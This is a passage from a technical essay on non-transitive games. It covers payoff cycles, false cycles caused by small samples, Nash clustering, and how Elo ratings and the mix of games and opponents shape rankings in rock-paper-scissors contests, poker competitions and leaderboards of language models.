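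Every cycle produces such reversals. For example, B beats N, but N does better than B against C. Reversals can also occur without a cycle, so finding that two strategies rank differently against different opponents does not establish non-transitivity.

### Luck does not make the cycle

Luck can produce a cycle in the results when there is none in the expected payoffs. Suppose three equally good players play one another once, with no ties. Two of the eight equally likely sets of winners form a cycle, so a quarter of such tournaments will appear non-transitive. Making each match a longer series doesn't lower that fraction if the players are equal. We can therefore claim that three strategies form a cycle only if all three margins are reliably different from zero.

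Real cycles remain after luck has averaged out. Bradley Efron's four dice, which Poddiakov (2018) describes in *Intransitive Machines*, are a well-known example.

| Die | Faces | Average roll |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2.67 |
| Yellow | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |
| Red | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.33 |
| Green | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 3.00 |

The blue die beats yellow, yellow beats red, red beats green, and green beats blue, each with a probability of exactly 2/3. Blue beats yellow even though it has the lowest average roll of the four. Poddiakov also builds cycles without chance. One uses three double gears. When they are joined in pairs, A turns faster than B, B turns faster than C, and C turns faster than A.

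*Optimal Play, Nontransitivity, and Nash Equilibria in Dice Bingo* (Hemmer and Ong, 2026) analyzes a game in which each player fills a three-by-three board with possible sums of two dice and marks off a matching square after each roll. The first to complete a line wins. Hemmer and Ong found three boards that beat one another in a cycle, and they computed every probability exactly, so sampling error cannot explain the cycle.

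They also compared a board that needs 12.77 rolls on average with one that needs 11.37. The slower board wins 53% of head-to-head games, so solo averages predict the wrong winner even for a single pair. Both players use the same rolls, so a 6 or a 7 helps both boards, and the separate averages don't capture how the two finishing times are related.

Cycles like these can arise when one result combines several comparisons. "Higher than" is transitive for numbers, but "rolls higher more often" combines 36 comparisons between the faces of two dice and needn't be transitive. Similarly, a group's preferences can be cyclic even if every voter's are consistent. If three voters rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) raises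 this problem for AI models ranked by human preferences.

### Loops in training

A learning program can also change its strategy over time in a loop, returning to strategies it used earlier. This training loop is different from a payoff cycle, which exists among fixed strategies.

Non-transitive results can make a program cycle through the same strategies. Suppose a poker program repeatedly switches to whichever of N, B, C and D does best against its current strategy. It moves from N to B, then to D, then to C, and then back to N. Each version beats the one before, by 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6 of a chip. Those gains add up to one chip, but the program ends with the strategy it started with. In an additive table, the same gains would have made the last version one chip better than the first.

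*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies loops in which players change their strategies in smaller steps. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Both players gradually shift towards the choice that has earned more so far. Their strategies keep circling the equilibrium, where each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability, and almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. Each player's average strategy over time still approaches the equilibrium.

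But a payoff cycle doesn't always produce a loop. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that beat the other three, rock, paper and scissors would still form a cycle, but always playing the new move would be the only equilibrium, and the same learning method would settle on it. A loop can also occur without a payoff cycle. Even in a one-player task, a program that adjusts a single setting in steps that are too large may keep jumping back and forth past the best value.

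## How many cycles real games contain

Researchers disagree about how often a strategy's results against some opponents fail to predict its results against others. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, write that most real-world games "demonstrate strong non-transitivity", citing the spinning-top study by Czarnecki and colleagues. Bertrand and colleagues claim nearly the opposite in their title, that real-world games are transitive, not additive. Wojciech Czarnecki and Gauthier Gidel co-wrote both the spinning-top study and Bertrand's paper.

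Both claims can be true because they concern different strategies. Games that last more than a few moves contain huge cycles among strategies that nobody trying to win would use. Among players who are trying to win, the ranking looks much closer to transitive, and chance could explain many of the cycles that researchers have reported.

### Moves as signals

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that long games contain every possible pattern of wins and losses. Their proof treats moves as signals. A player who picks one of eight harmless moves sends the opponent three bits of information, because each move can stand for a different three-digit binary number. They call a game n-bit communicative if each player can send the other n bits before the position rules out a win or a loss.

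Take any table of wins, draws and losses for 2ⁿ strategies, rounding down if 2ⁿ isn't a whole number. The theorem says that an n-bit communicative game contains a set of strategies that produces exactly this table. To construct them:

1. Give each strategy its own number.
2. Have each strategy spell out its number in its opening moves and read the opponent's number from theirs.
3. Have both strategies look up their pairing in the table.
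4. Have both follow a prearranged sequence of moves that leads to the result in the table. The designated loser cooperates.

The table can be anything, so it can contain a cycle that runs through all 2ⁿ strategies.

Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, and 2 to the power 5.58 is about 47.8, so every pattern on 47 strategies occurs somewhere in the game. In Go, each player can fill their own 180-point half of the board without capturing anything. The order in which they place the stones carries about 1,000 bits, and either player can still resign afterwards. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, a number with 302 digits. These figures are lower bounds, and a game can have cycles even when it allows zero bits, as rock-paper-scissors does because the first move settles the result.

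The theorem shows that the third premise cannot hold for every strategy in such a game, but it implies very little about ordinary players. A Go player who fills half the board in a coded order and then resigns on cue isn't trying to win, and Czarnecki and colleagues themselves think people are unlikely to play this way.

Czarnecki and colleagues got a more informative result by restricting tic-tac-toe to programs that look a fixed number of moves ahead, from zero to nine, and computing the bound for each depth. The bound fell rapidly as the programs looked further ahead, because more of their moves were forced and fewer were free to use as signals. This result covers all strategies of each type, not just a sample. But it measures how much room the game leaves for cycles, and real players may use little of it.

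### Nash clustering

To see where cycles occur among actual programs, Czarnecki and colleagues sort the strategies in a payoff table into layers, using a method they call Nash clustering:

1. Find an equilibrium of the game in which each player picks a strategy from the table.
2. Put every strategy that the equilibrium uses into the first cluster.
3. Remove those strategies and repeat with the rest until none remain.

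In rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move that beats the other three, the first cluster contains only the new move. The second contains rock, paper and scissors, because their equilibrium uses all three. If no two strategies tie, every cluster has one member exactly when the set is transitive. Each cluster as a whole does at least as well as any later one. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore use a cluster's position to measure strength and its size to measure non-transitivity.

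Unlike the cyclic part of the Hodge decomposition, this measure ignores how additive the margins are. The transitive table with c = 0.5 in the previous section has three clusters of one strategy each, even though more than half of it is cyclic by the Hodge measure.

Cluster size has two weaknesses. First, ties inflate it. Two perfect Connect Four players tie with each other and lose to nobody, so they share the top cluster without forming a cycle. Second, it can depend on which equilibrium the method finds. The four strategies in the three-card poker game have one equilibrium that uses only N and D, another that uses N, B and C, and a third that uses all four. Czarnecki and colleagues always choose the equilibrium that spreads its probabilities most evenly, which here gives a cluster of four. They acknowledge that this choice can make the top of the picture wider than necessary.

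The method also treats small margins like large ones. If A beats B and B beats C in every game, and C beats A in 50.1% of games, all three are in one cluster. An error of a fraction of a percentage point in that last result can therefore change the cluster size from one to three.

### A thousand programs per game

Real games have too many strategies to list. Tic-tac-toe alone has about 10⁵⁶⁷ that behave differently. Czarnecki and colleagues instead generated 2,000 programs for each of eight small or medium-sized board games, including Connect Four. Removing programs with identical results left about 1,000 per game. Some programs looked a fixed number of moves ahead and moved at random when this didn't settle the choice. Others estimated the value of a move by simulating 10, 100 or 1,000 continuations. Each type had 50 versions with different random seeds. Every pair of programs played twice,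 switching seats for the second game. The researchers also used the results of 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program.

In all nine games, including Connect Four, the clusters were largest at medium strength and shrank towards the top and bottom, as predicted. The results look like a spinning top when plotted with strength on the vertical axis and cluster size as the width.

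Of the 2,000 programs in the sample, 900 played to lose. They account for the narrow bottom, since few strategies can lose to everything else. They probably did not affect the narrow top, since a program that plays to lose seldom beats a strong one. Because nearly half of the sample played to lose, a program of middling strength may be quite a poor player.

Random seeds also affect the number of cycles. A program that moves at random with a fixed seed always makes the same move in the same position, so it is a pure strategy and its cycles are real. But its result against another such program is much like the result of two ordinary games between random players. Suppose 50 equally good programs play one another once from each seat and every game is a coin flip. A program beats another only by winning both games, which happens a quarter of the time, so three programs form a cycle with a probability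 of 2 × (1/4)³, or 1/32. Fifty programs make 19,600 groups of three, so about 600 would form cycles. None of these cycles would remain if each program drew new random numbers for every game and the researchers averaged the results. Many trained agents do draw new random numbers for every game, and their expected payoffs could have far fewer cycles.

The spinning-top shape is also easy to produce artificially. Czarnecki and colleagues did so by giving 1,000 imaginary strategies scores from a bell curve, setting each payoff to the difference in scores, and adding a random number for each pair. Many strategies near the middle of the curve have similar scores, so small random effects are enough to turn their order into cycles. They offer this as a simple model of games of skill. It also means we cannot tell from the shape alone whether cycles come from real interactions between styles or from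 measurement error. In a separate test, adding noise to a table generated from Elo ratings made its clusters much larger.

### Cycles in a solved game

Connect Four has a known solution, yet programs that play it still form cycles. Suppose three players, A, B and C, each know one trap and fall for another. A's trap works on B, B's works on C, and C's works on A, so they form a cycle. A perfect player falls for none of the traps and at worst breaks even over two games, moving first in one and second in the other. Finding such a player doesn't change how the other three do against one another.

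In a game without chance or hidden information, some strategy that never randomises cannot lose on balance, so it can't be part of a cycle. Strategies close to it have fewer weaknesses for others to exploit, which partly explains the narrow top. The strongest programs in the Connect Four sample were still far from perfect, though. They looked at most nine moves ahead or ran 1,000 simulations, while the first player's forced win can take until the 41st disc. Cycles can also occur at a high level of play. Go has one that includes a superhuman program, as a later section describes.

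Poker is different because its equilibrium strategies bluff and call at random, so any pure strategy has some opponent that beats it. The top cluster has to include all the pure strategies that an equilibrium mixes, and there may be many. Czarnecki and colleagues found no spinning top in Kuhn poker, the source of the three-card game in the previous section. The clusters kept growing towards the top, as they did in Blotto, a game in which players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields.

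The Kuhn poker measurement is noisy because Czarnecki and colleagues averaged 100 simulated deals per pairing. In the simplified version, B's edge over N is 1/6 of a chip, which is about the same size as the standard error that 100 deals in each seat would give (about 0.16). But the theoretical reason for a wide top in poker doesn't depend on this measurement. The conclusion that cycles fade with skill therefore applies better to Connect Four than to poker, at least when the poker strategies don't randomise. It may not apply to Pong either, since both players move at once.

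### Human chess and Xiangqi

Programs may have different weaknesses from people, so Sanjaya, Wang and Yang looked for the same shape in human games in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021). They collected over a billion games from two online platforms, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server, and used a random sample of 120,000 games a month from Lichess, the larger source.

They grouped players into narrow rating bands and treated each band as a strategy. The payoff of one band against another was its average score over games with white and games with black, with a win worth +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If a combination of bands and colours had no games, they used the score that the Elo formula predicts. They then measured the sizes of the Nash clusters and counted cycles of three strategies.

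Both measures peaked at ratings of about 1300 to 1700 and were lower on either side. This pattern held for each year of Lichess data from 2013 to 2020 and for one year from the other platform. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest this may be why many players get stuck at these ratings, since they have to learn to counter many styles. Most players do have ratings in this range, but that would be expected if ratings follow a bell curve, so it is weak evidence for their explanation.

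A rating band is also a poor stand-in for a strategy. Two players rated 1500 may beat quite different opponents, and averaging their results hides any cycle they belong to. Chance can easily create false cycles between neighbouring bands. According to the Elo formula, a player rated ten points above the opponent should average about 0.029 per game. Detecting this difference takes about 4,600 games by the sample-size formula, or somewhat fewer if many games are draws. With fewer games, the lower band will often appear to beat the higher one.

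Filling gaps with Elo predictions, which are transitive by design, could also have helped produce the spinning-top shape. If gaps are more common at very high and very low ratings, where there are fewer players, the predictions will remove cycles where the spinning top is supposed to be narrow.

If chess is not additive, the ratings that define the bands depend partly on who plays whom. Hamilton and colleagues add that a platform's ratings may never settle when it uses current ratings to choose opponents.

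Researchers could test for false cycles by fitting one rating per band, simulating results from those ratings with the same number of games in every pairing, and counting the cycles. Any cycles in the simulated data would be due to chance, so the real data would be evidence of true cycles only if it contained more. Sanjaya and colleagues report no such test.

There is much less data on Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. *JiangJun* (Li, Xiong et al., 2023) applied the same method to just over 10,000 human games and again found the largest clusters at middling ratings. Even with only 50 rating bands, each pairing would have had about eight games on average. The average result over eight games has a standard error of about 0.35 (somewhat less with draws), which is larger than most differences between nearby bands.

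Li and colleagues also report a cycle among three versions of one Xiangqi program, saved at different points while it learned by playing itself. The first version beat the second with probability 0.62, and the second beat the third with probability 0.54. They then write that the second beat the first with probability 0.63, which contradicts the first figure, so they presumably mean that the third beat the first. Each pair played at least 100 games. The standard error at 100 games is about 0.05, so 0.62 and 0.63 are reliably above one half, but 0.54 is not. Confirming that 0.54 is above one half would take about 600 games. The three versions may well form a cycle, but it's also possible that the third beats both of the others.

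Training experiments give indirect evidence that cycles matter. Czarnecki and colleagues simulated a learner that keeps a fixed number of strategies and repeatedly replaces the oldest with the weakest one that beats the group on average. Small groups cycled, while groups above a critical size nearly always reached the strongest strategies. Sanjaya and colleagues found that a group of 50 was enough with the human chess tables. But the learner used the same payoff tables, so any false cycles in them could also have kept it from reaching the strongest strategies.

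### Transitive but not additive

Bertrand and colleagues observe that Elo ratings work reasonably well for many groups of players. They ask whether Elo's errors come from cycles or from margins that aren't additive.

Their method uses the disc game from the previous section, in which each player has two numbers, u and v. They take the logarithm of the odds for every pairing, split the table of results into a sum of disc games, and examine the largest one. They describe the whole game as mainly transitive if that disc game is transitive, and as mainly cyclic if it is cyclic.

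A transitive disc has a simple interpretation. Bertrand and colleagues show that its coordinates can always be chosen so that v is positive for every player. If r stands for u divided by v, the log-odds of a beating b are

u_a v_b − v_a u_b = v_a v_b (r_a − r_b)

The player with the higher r always has the advantage, so r gives the correct order. The v's determine the size of the advantage. Elo is the special case in which all players have the same v.

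The three players that Elo misranked in the previous section fit this formula. Player 1 wins 55% of games against each of the other two, and player 2 wins 95% against player 3.

| | r | v |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 2 | 0.083 |
| Player 2 | 1 | 2.43 |
| Player 3 | 0 | 1.21 |

Player 1 has the highest r but a very small v, so all of player 1's games are nearly even. Player 2's large v leads to lopsided results against player 3, which raise player 2's Elo rating.

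A single disc can fit any table of three players, so testing it requires a larger table. On tables from real games, including chess and StarCraft II, Bertrand and colleagues' ratings, which give each player two numbers, predicted results significantly better than Elo. Elo therefore leaves something out, but the players don't necessarily form cycles, because a transitive disc can produce the same improvement.

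A "mainly transitive" game can still contain cycles, because if the largest disc is transitive, all the others are cyclic. The cyclic discs have little effect on a pairing with a large margin, but they can reverse a close one. Cycles are therefore most likely among players of similar strength, as in the spinning-top picture. These players are also the hardest to put in order from a limited number of games.

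Vadori and Savani argue that Elo needn't misrank a transitive set. They show that its ratings give the correct order after a suitable transformation of the payoffs. Their neural network method prioritizes predicting who beats whom over predicting by how much. This helps with ranking, but it doesn't make the original payoffs additive.

### Language models and false cycles

Larger tournaments produce more false cycles because each group of three equally good players has a one-in-four chance of producing one. Eight such players make 56 groups of three, and on average 14 of these will appear to form cycles if no pairing ends level. Real differences in strength lower this number if there are enough games to reveal them.

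Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues measured this effect in Game Arena, Kaggle's platform for language models. One of its games is Werewolf, in which eight players talk and vote. Two are secretly werewolves, and the other six try to identify them. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often each did better than the other when both played in the same game. They then drew an arrow from the model that did better more often to the other and looked for cycles.

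The complete set of 31,472 games had no cycles. To estimate the uncertainty, 1,000 random samples of the same size were drawn, allowing games to repeat, and these averaged 0.047 cycles each. Samples of only 1,000 games averaged 2.048 cycles. An evaluator who had stopped after 1,000 games would probably have reported cycles that more data would have removed.

This is good evidence that small samples create false cycles, but Werewolf is a weak test for real ones. One model can do better than another only if they are on opposite teams, and the result also depends on the six other players. Averaging over many combinations of teammates could hide a style that works well against one particular model.

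Chess and poker are better tests because they are played head to head. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues counted cycles only in Werewolf, but the results they describe for chess and poker give some indication of how many cycles those games contain.

In chess, each of the 11 models played 40 games against each of the others. Ignoring draws, a model needs to win about 65% of 40 games for its advantage to be reliable, which corresponds to a gap of about 110 Elo points. In any cycle, at least one model beats a higher-rated one, so a reliable cycle would include at least one clear upset. The paper describes no such upset. The two strongest models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, were nearly even with each other and almost 300 points ahead of the third. The order was almost the same when the games started from 20 different openings. The chess results therefore offer no evidence of a cycle beyond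 what sampling error could produce.

In poker, each pair of the ten models played 20,000 hands, in episodes of 100. If each episode counts as one match, each pair played 200 matches, and a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. GPT-5.2 beat every opponent, so it can't be part of a cycle.

The next few models come close to a cycle. o3 won 52% of its matches against Claude Opus 4.5, and Opus won 59% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. A transitive order would require o3 to beat Sonnet, but they split their matches evenly. The tie makes these results non-transitive, but o3's 52% is well within the margin of error of an even split, so the three could easily have a transitive order.

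GPT-5 mini's results are a stronger hint of a cycle. It had by far the worst average, losing 95 big blinds per 100 hands, and lost heavily to seven opponents. Yet it won 55% of its matches against Gemini 3 Flash and 65% against Gemini 3 Pro. The 55% could be luck, but the 65% is about four standard errors above one half. If Gemini 3 Pro reliably beat any of the seven models that beat GPT-5 mini, the three would form a cycle too large to attribute to sampling error. The results that the paper describes rule out GPT-5.2 and o3 as the third model. They leave five candidates, including Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, whose average was slightly below Gemini 3 Pro's, but don't establish that any of them completes the cycle.

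Even a complete cycle in these win rates might not be a cycle in expected payoffs, because a model can win most of its matches narrowly and lose the rest by a lot. Grok 4 had the third-highest average in chips, although it beat only three of its nine opponents in more than half of their matches.

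## Average results against a field of opponents

The most common meaning of "better" is a higher average return. An average needs a field, which is the set of opponents a strategy meets and the share of games it plays against each. If w(x) is the share of games against opponent x, strategy a's average return is the sum of w(x) f(a, x) over all opponents. When a and b face the same field, the gap between their averages is

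the sum over x of w(x) [f(a, x) − f(b, x)]

If a does at least as well as b against every opponent, a's average is at least as high as b's in any field. If a does better against some opponents and worse against others, their order depends on how common each kind of opponent is. So an average ranks strategies only for a particular field, even when every strategy has faced the same opponents over enough games for luck to average out.

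### Copied entrants

In the three-strategy table at c = 0.7, A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1, and C beats A by 0.1. If k identical copies of A play a round-robin with one B and one C, the copies tie with each other. Each A earns 1 from B and loses 0.1 to C, for a total of 0.9. B loses 1 to each A and earns 1 from C, for a total of 1 − k. C earns 0.1 from each A and loses 1 to B, for a total of 0.1k − 1.

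| Copies of A | Each A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.8 | A, C, B |
| 10 | 0.9 | −9 | 0 | A, C, B |
| 20 | 0.9 | −19 | 1.0 | C, A, B |

With two copies of A in the field, C ranks above B, although B beats C every time they play. With twenty copies, C ranks first. The strategies and the payoffs between them have not changed.

A field can also reverse the order of two strategies when there is no cycle. At c = 0.5, A beats B and C, and B beats C. With three copies of C in the field, A earns 0.8 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.1 and B earns −0.8 + 3 × 0.8 = 1.6, so B finishes above A. This can't happen in an additive table, because the bracket in the formula is the difference between two scores, which is the same for every opponent.

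Exact copies are rare in AI evaluation, but near-copies are common because developers release many versions of the same system. Plomecka and colleagues' leaderboard includes 39 models, of which 14 come from OpenAI and 12 from Anthropic. If several versions share a weakness, a model that exploits it benefits against each one.

### What a fitted rating means

Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings take account of who the opponents were, so they may look like a way around this problem. Both use the same model, in which player a beats player b with probability

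p = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_b − r_a)/400))

A lead of 100 points predicts a 64% chance of winning. The two methods differ in how they find the ratings. Elo updates both players after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − p)

Here the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K scales the rating changes. With K = 20, a player who is 100 points ahead gains 7.2 points for a win and drops 12.8 for a loss. If that player wins 64% of the time, the rating stays the same on average. If the player wins less often, it tends to fall.

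A Bradley-Terry fit chooses the ratings that make the full set of results most probable. The derivative of the log-probability of the results with respect to a player's rating is proportional to the number of games the player won minus the number the model predicts. At the best fit, this derivative is zero for every player, so each player's actual and predicted wins match.

Hamilton and colleagues explain that, for a fixed schedule, Elo ratings move toward the same point, the maximum-likelihood fit. The ratings never quite settle there, because every new game changes two of them, but they tend to stay close.

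When the model is false, the fit guarantees little more than predicted win totals that match the actual ones. Rock, paper and scissors each win half their games in a balanced round-robin, so they get equal ratings and the model predicts even odds in every pairing. Those ratings correctly summarise how many games each move won against the field, but they are useless for predicting a particular pairing.

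Copies of a strategy also distort ratings. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, give a transitive example in which A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%. Fitting the model to one copy of each strategy gives A a 78% chance against C, which is already too low. With ten copies of B in the field, the prediction drops to about 63%. Most games now involve B, which is nearly even with both A and C, so the fit moves their ratings closer together to match those results.

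If the field in the c = 0.7 example included twenty copies of A, C would also have the highest Elo rating, because it would win the most games.

### The rock-paper-scissors contests

Darse Billings organised two contests for rock-paper-scissors programs, in September 1999 and July 2000 (International Computer Games Association, *Roshambo*). Each match lasted 1,000 rounds, and each program could see all the earlier rounds of the match. A program that adapts during a match is still a single strategy, because its rule for responding to each possible history stays the same.

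The equilibrium strategy, playing at random, averages zero against any opponent. Billings (1999), in *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, told entrants that they could not submit it and shouldn't want to, because it was guaranteed to finish in the middle of the rankings. The contests rewarded programs that found patterns in an opponent's play. To supply some patterns, Billings added simple "dummy bots" to the field. One always plays rock, and another, R226BOT, plays scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each.

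"Always rock" wins 60% of rounds against R226BOT and loses 20%, so it gains about 400 points per match. No strategy has a higher expected score against R226BOT, because R226BOT's choices are random and don't depend on past rounds. "Always rock" would therefore rank first or joint first in a field made up entirely of R226BOTs, but it came second to last in the field described below.

Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder won the first contest. It predicts the opponent's next move in several ways, for example from the opponent's most frequent move or from what happened after similar stretches of play. From each prediction it builds six strategies, including some that allow for an opponent who has anticipated its reply. It then plays whichever strategy would have done best so far. Andrzej Nagorko's Greenberg won the second contest by extending this design, and Iocaine Powder came third. Bédard-Couture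 and Kharma (2019), in *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm*, note that Iocaine Powder inspired most of the new algorithms.

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) later turned 43 of these programs, 25 entrants and 18 dummy bots, into a benchmark. Each pair played 1,000 matches. The paper scores each program by its average return per match and by its worst average loss to any program in the population, then subtracts the second from the first to get a combined score.

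| Program | Average return | Rank by average | Worst loss | Rank by combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 1 | 3.6 | 1 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.0 | 2 | 5.0 | 2 |
| Phasenbott | 232.2 | 3 | 111.7 | 7 |
| Halbot | 212.4 | 4 | 176.2 | 15 |
| Biopic | 196.4 | 6 | 36.7 | 3 |
| RussRocker4 | 172.3 | 8 | 529.8 | 29 |
| Random | 0.2 | 27 | 1.2 | 17 |
| Always rock | −610.1 | 42 | 1,000.0 | 42 |

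Greenberg leads by a wide margin, but only five of the 42 other programs do worse than Greenberg against every opponent. Some of the remaining 37 could be exceptions only because of ties or sampling error. Each of the others does better than Greenberg against at least one opponent, and would rank above it in a field containing enough copies of that opponent.

The random program finished 27th, somewhat below the middle. The averages in a zero-sum round-robin add up to zero, but the median needn't be zero. A few programs lost so heavily that most of the others finished with a positive average. The five weakest programs account for 71% of the sum of the negative averages, so the ranking depends heavily on how well a program exploits very weak opponents.

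Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, is an example from the same benchmark. The researchers gave it the history of the match, had it predict the opponent's next move, and played the move that beats the prediction. Its average of 201.0 would have placed it sixth among the programs. But more than half of its points came from matches against the five weakest programs, and without those matches its average would have been 99. It lost on average to each of the eight programs with the highest averages, although three of those losses were small enough to be chance.

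Counting matches won, regardless of the margin, would reduce the influence of the weakest programs. Beating "always rock" by 1,000 points would then count for no more than beating Greenberg by ten. RPSContest, a later online contest, ranks programs by the share of matches they win and stops a match once one side can no longer be overtaken. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the top programs win 80% to 90% of their matches, and random ones win about 50%, which puts them near the middle of the leaderboard.

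The combined score also requires choosing how much weight to give the worst loss. This weight hardly affects first place, since Greenberg stays ahead of the random program until the worst loss counts more than about 117 times as much as the average. It matters a lot for lower places, where Biopic overtakes Phasenbott once the worst loss counts about half as much as the average. The worst loss also depends on which programs are in the population. Training new opponents specifically to exploit each program raised the mean worst loss from 316 to 420 points.

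The supplement to *Population-dependent agent performance in non-transitive games*, by Deng, Xu and colleagues, describes a newer benchmark with 54 agents, three versions each of 18 methods. The methods include simple rules, statistical predictors and small neural networks. The researchers tuned the neural networks on a separate set of 19 agents to avoid fitting them to the final field. They found 177 cycles of three among those 19 agents.

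That is a large number, but 19 agents form 969 groups of three, and about 242 of these would form cycles by chance if every pairing were a coin flip. The count alone can't establish how many of the cycles are real. A second tournament included nine stronger agents and left out those that were easiest to exploit. The same type of network, a recurrent one that carries memory from round to round, still came first. A leader can therefore keep its place when the field changes, even in a game as cyclic as rock-paper-scissors.

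### Two ways to name a poker champion

The Annual Computer Poker Competition named winners by two rules. Under the first, all the programs played one another and the one with the highest total winnings won. The second removed the program with the lowest winnings, recalculated the totals without the games against it, and repeated this until a winner was left. In the 2010 event for two-player limit hold'em, PULPO won by total winnings and Rockhopper won by elimination.

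The two rules can disagree because each elimination changes the field. In the c = 0.7 table with two copies of A, the A's finish first by total winnings with 0.9 each, while C has −0.8 and B has −1. The elimination rule removes B, from which the A's had earned all their profit. Each A then loses 0.1 to C, so C has +0.2 and wins under the elimination rule.

Ranking by total winnings rewards a program for taking chips from weak opponents, while elimination gives more weight to results against the programs that survive longest. For example, Chinchilla won more than half of its points against the five weakest rock-paper-scissors programs, and an elimination rule would have removed those programs early, along with the points.

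However, copies can also change the result under elimination. With one A in the field, C has the lowest total and is eliminated first, and A then beats B. Adding a second copy of A makes C the winner. A strategy can therefore lose under elimination because it has a duplicate, while under total winnings A would stay first with up to 18 copies and tie with C at 19.

### A leaderboard over ten games

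AI evaluation currently relies mostly on fitted ratings. The ten-game leaderboard of Plomecka and colleagues includes no-limit hold'em and Connect Four (listed as Four in a Row). Each match counts as a win, a draw or a loss. A poker match lasts 100 hands, so a model gets the same credit for winning one chip as for winning a thousand. The leaderboard weights the ten games equally by dividing the weight of each match by the number of matches in that game.

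In the November 2026 release, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with a rating of 424, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 361 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 356. The ranks below are out of 39 models, except in poker, where 28 have ratings.

| Model | Overall | Connect Four | Poker | Dots and Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1 | none | 39 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 2 | none | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 3 | 3 | none | 1 |
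| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 16 | 3 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17 | 10 | 28 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33 | 34 | 7 | 38 |

The choice of games affects the average in the same way as the choice of opponents. The overall leader is last at Dots and Boxes, a game in which players draw lines to complete squares. None of the top three models overall has a poker rating, because the poker data are about a month older than the rest. Gemini 3.5 Flash is tenth at Connect Four and last at poker, while GPT-5.6 Luna is near the bottom at Connect Four and seventh at poker.

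The top of the ranking is still quite stable. Plomecka and colleagues left out each game in turn, and the same four models kept the top four places every time. They also tried six other ways of combining the games, and each kept at least four of the top five. A model that is strong at most games will do well under most weightings, just as Greenberg would do well against most fields of opponents.

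The ratings themselves are less stable. Fifteen models stayed the same between the first release, which had 23 models, and the November release, which had 39. The researchers fixed the scale so that the average rating of these fifteen wouldn't change. GPT-5.5 still fell from 311 to 284, and the 95% intervals around its two ratings don't overlap. The field had changed, because sixteen new models had joined and eight of the old ones had returned with updated software. Only two of the 105 pairs among the fifteen unchanged models switched order.

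A simulation in the same study shows how the schedule can change a rating. The researchers removed each model in turn and re-entered it, drawing its results from the ratings already fitted for each game. Within each game, one rating per model set the odds of every simulated result, so no game contained a cycle. Yet the three top models ended 61 to 71 points below their actual overall ratings. Chance did not cause the drop, since replacing the random results with their expected values moved no model's final rating by more than 2.5 points.

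The difference came from the mix of opponents. The simulated scheduler nearly always stopped a very lopsided pairing after two matches, while the real one had run about seven on average. The re-entered models therefore played a larger share of their matches against close opponents. A model may be far ahead of an opponent at chess and level with it at bargaining. A single overall rating can't fit both results, so it changes with how many matches of each kind go into the fit.

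### When the average is the right measure

Despite these problems, average returns suit a player who will meet opponents drawn at random from a known population and wants to win as much as possible. That player's expected winnings per game equal the average return over the population, so the best strategy is the one with the highest average, even if some strategies beat each other in a cycle. A player about to enter the rock-paper-scissors field should prefer Greenberg, which earns 288 points a match, to the equilibrium strategy, which earns nothing.

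Copies of a strategy distort the average result if they make the field less like the opponents a player will actually meet. If a developer enters twenty versions of A to influence a tournament, the result is misleading. But if 20 of every 22 opponents on a gaming site play A, C is the right choice there, and counting A only once would give the wrong answer.

It is hard to know who those opponents will be. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues tested how well an average carries over to new ones. They trained a neural network against the whole population of rock-paper-scissors programs, and it averaged 220 points a match. They then trained networks against only 33 of the programs and measured them against the other ten, repeating this with 50 different splits. These networks averaged 120 to 130 points against the unfamiliar programs. They still won comfortably, so they had learned something general,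 but an evaluator who knew only the first figure would have expected nearly twice as many points.

That test was fairly easy, because the unfamiliar programs came from the same contests as the familiar ones and none had changed in response to the network. When a program competes regularly, its opponents have a reason to look for a strategy that beats it. RussRocker4 averages 172 points a match against the field, but one program in that field beats it by about 530. If its other opponents switch to that program, the old average will no longer predict its score.

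## Results against the strongest possible opponent

An average return stops being a good guide once the opponents change. A player who can't predict the opponents may prefer to judge each strategy by its exploitability, or average loss to a best response. In a symmetric zero-sum game,

exploitability(a) = the maximum over b of f(b, a)

where b can be any strategy at all, whether or not anyone has ever played it. The maximum is never negative, because a copy of a already earns zero. By this standard a strategy is better if its exploitability is lower, and nothing improves on an equilibrium strategy, whose exploitability is zero.

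### Worst-case and average order in three-card poker

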